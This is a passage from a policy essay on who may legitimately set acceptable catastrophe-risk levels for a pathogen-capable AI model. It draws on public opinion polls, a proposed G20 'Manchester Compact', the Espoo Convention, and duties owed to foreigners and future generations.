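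These answers don't establish a single risk tolerance. If the other half would take the 1% risk, at least 44% of respondents both want aviation-level safety and would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. Fischhoff's argument could explain this, because the second question included large benefits and the first included none. Respondents who supported the delay preferred a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but they may not find 0.5% acceptable.

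The aviation standard is also ambiguous. It could mean that each person's yearly risk of death should be below 1 in 30 million. The pathogen model meets that limit, since its risk to each American is about 1 in 1.7 billion. But if the standard means that the yearly chance of a catastrophe should be below 1 in 30 million, the model exceeds the limit by a factor of 6,000. A government could claim public support for either reading, so a survey meant to guide a legal limit would have to specify the harm, the period and the alternatives.

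Survey answers also depend on the options given. The Minderoo Foundation (2026), which campaigns on AI in Australia, found that people liked a "balanced approach" to regulation best, but 69% chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones.

Americans disagree about who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which the technology industry was the most popular choice, with 28%. But 61% chose some level of government, split among state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a CBS News/YouGov poll that month, people wanted companies and government to manage AI together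 (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

People can want the government to act without trusting it to act well. In May, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

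Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) reports that majorities in all 11 countries in a 2024 survey favoured an independent authority for generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. However, the more independent an authority is from politicians, the less it can claim their mandate. Parliament could keep that mandate by setting the risk level itself and giving the authority independence only over testing and enforcement.

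### When the risk crosses a border

Even perfect democratic procedures in one country give no say to most of the people a pathogen could reach. If its victims were spread evenly across the world's population, only about 4% would be Americans. A US agency that counted only American deaths would treat an attack that kills 1,000 people as one that kills about 42. If the agency set the maximum acceptable probability of an attack in inverse proportion to the deaths it counted, it would accept a probability about 24 times higher than an agency that counted everyone.

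Britain depends heavily on other countries' decisions because it hosts few frontier developers. The best known, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. A British regulator could ban the sale of the pathogen model in Britain, but an attacker abroad could still use it and the disease could still reach Britain. The government's AI Security Institute can't always get access to the models it worries about. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

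Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. 10 Downing Street says the agreement is built around the four principles he gave to MPs, which include human control and independent checks. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before this year's G20 summit in Miami. Burnham is also offering other governments the expertise of the institute, whose budget is about eight times that of its American equivalent, according to the Associated Press.

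As proposed, the compact would let each government choose its own risk level. In a September speech to the United Nations, Burnham modelled it on the G20's small working groups after the 2008 financial crisis, whose principles each country then put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026)). Two governments could both promise independent checks while one tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million. Britain would still be exposed to whatever risk the laxer government accepted.

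Burnham says elected governments must make the fundamental decisions about AI. But the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose people can't vote their governments out. Its members have about two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), so about a third of humanity would not be represented in the negotiations.

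The larger obstacle is that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, doesn't want international guardrails. Trump has said that slowing AI would help China. His position also has a democratic defence, since Americans can vote out their own government but not a G20 working group. That defence doesn't apply to anyone outside the United States. In a six-country Politico poll reported in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), almost half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the country should stay ahead in AI even if that meant taking risks. Other countries would share those risks. *Burnham* (Hornung, 2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that bringing the United States and China together on AI supervision "feels challenging".

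Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, most European countries must notify and consult their neighbours before approving projects, such as nuclear power stations, that could seriously harm them. The neighbours can comment on a project but cannot veto it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. A similar rule for AI would require a government to give other countries its risk estimate for a model before approving the model's release. This would be easier to negotiate than a common risk level, although secrecy about weapons would limit what governments could share.

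### Foreigners and future people

A sceptic can accept the arguments for public decisions and still say that no state can consent for foreigners, who have no vote in it, or for people not yet born. On this view, when the US government approves the pathogen model, an Indian family is no better off than if the developer had decided alone. The family might even be worse off if the approval protects the developer from lawsuits. Governments also have interests, such as military advantage and tax revenue, that could lead them to accept more danger than a cautious company would.

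The usual answer is that companies do worse on the same test. A developer's board can't consent for foreigners either, or even for its own country's citizens. Shareholders can remove the directors, but the public can't, and in most countries no law makes the board explain why it accepted a risk. If India's government objects, it can use treaties and diplomacy to press Washington for a stricter rule on all American developers, while a single company would have to give up sales to meet India's demands. This answer shows that a public decision is better than a private one, but not that foreigners have a duty to accept the result.

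A government could strengthen its claim to legitimacy by counting foreign deaths equally with those of its own citizens and letting foreign victims seek compensation. Under Hansson's test, the system must work to the advantage of each person at risk, so access to the medicines would matter too. If Americans received most of the benefit while people worldwide faced the danger, the arrangement would fail that test no matter how democratic the American decision was.

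Future people can't vote or bargain over today's decisions, or claim compensation for a catastrophe that prevents them from being born. But they would also inherit the benefits of AI, so they might not want governments to refuse every risk. A present government can do the most for them by avoiding decisions that its successors can't reverse. A later government can withdraw a model that runs on its developer's servers, but no one can recall an open-weight model that people have copied, or undo an extinction. An election gives a government a few years of authority, which is a reasonable basis for approving a model that can be withdrawn but a poor one for approving an open-weight release or accepting a risk of extinction.
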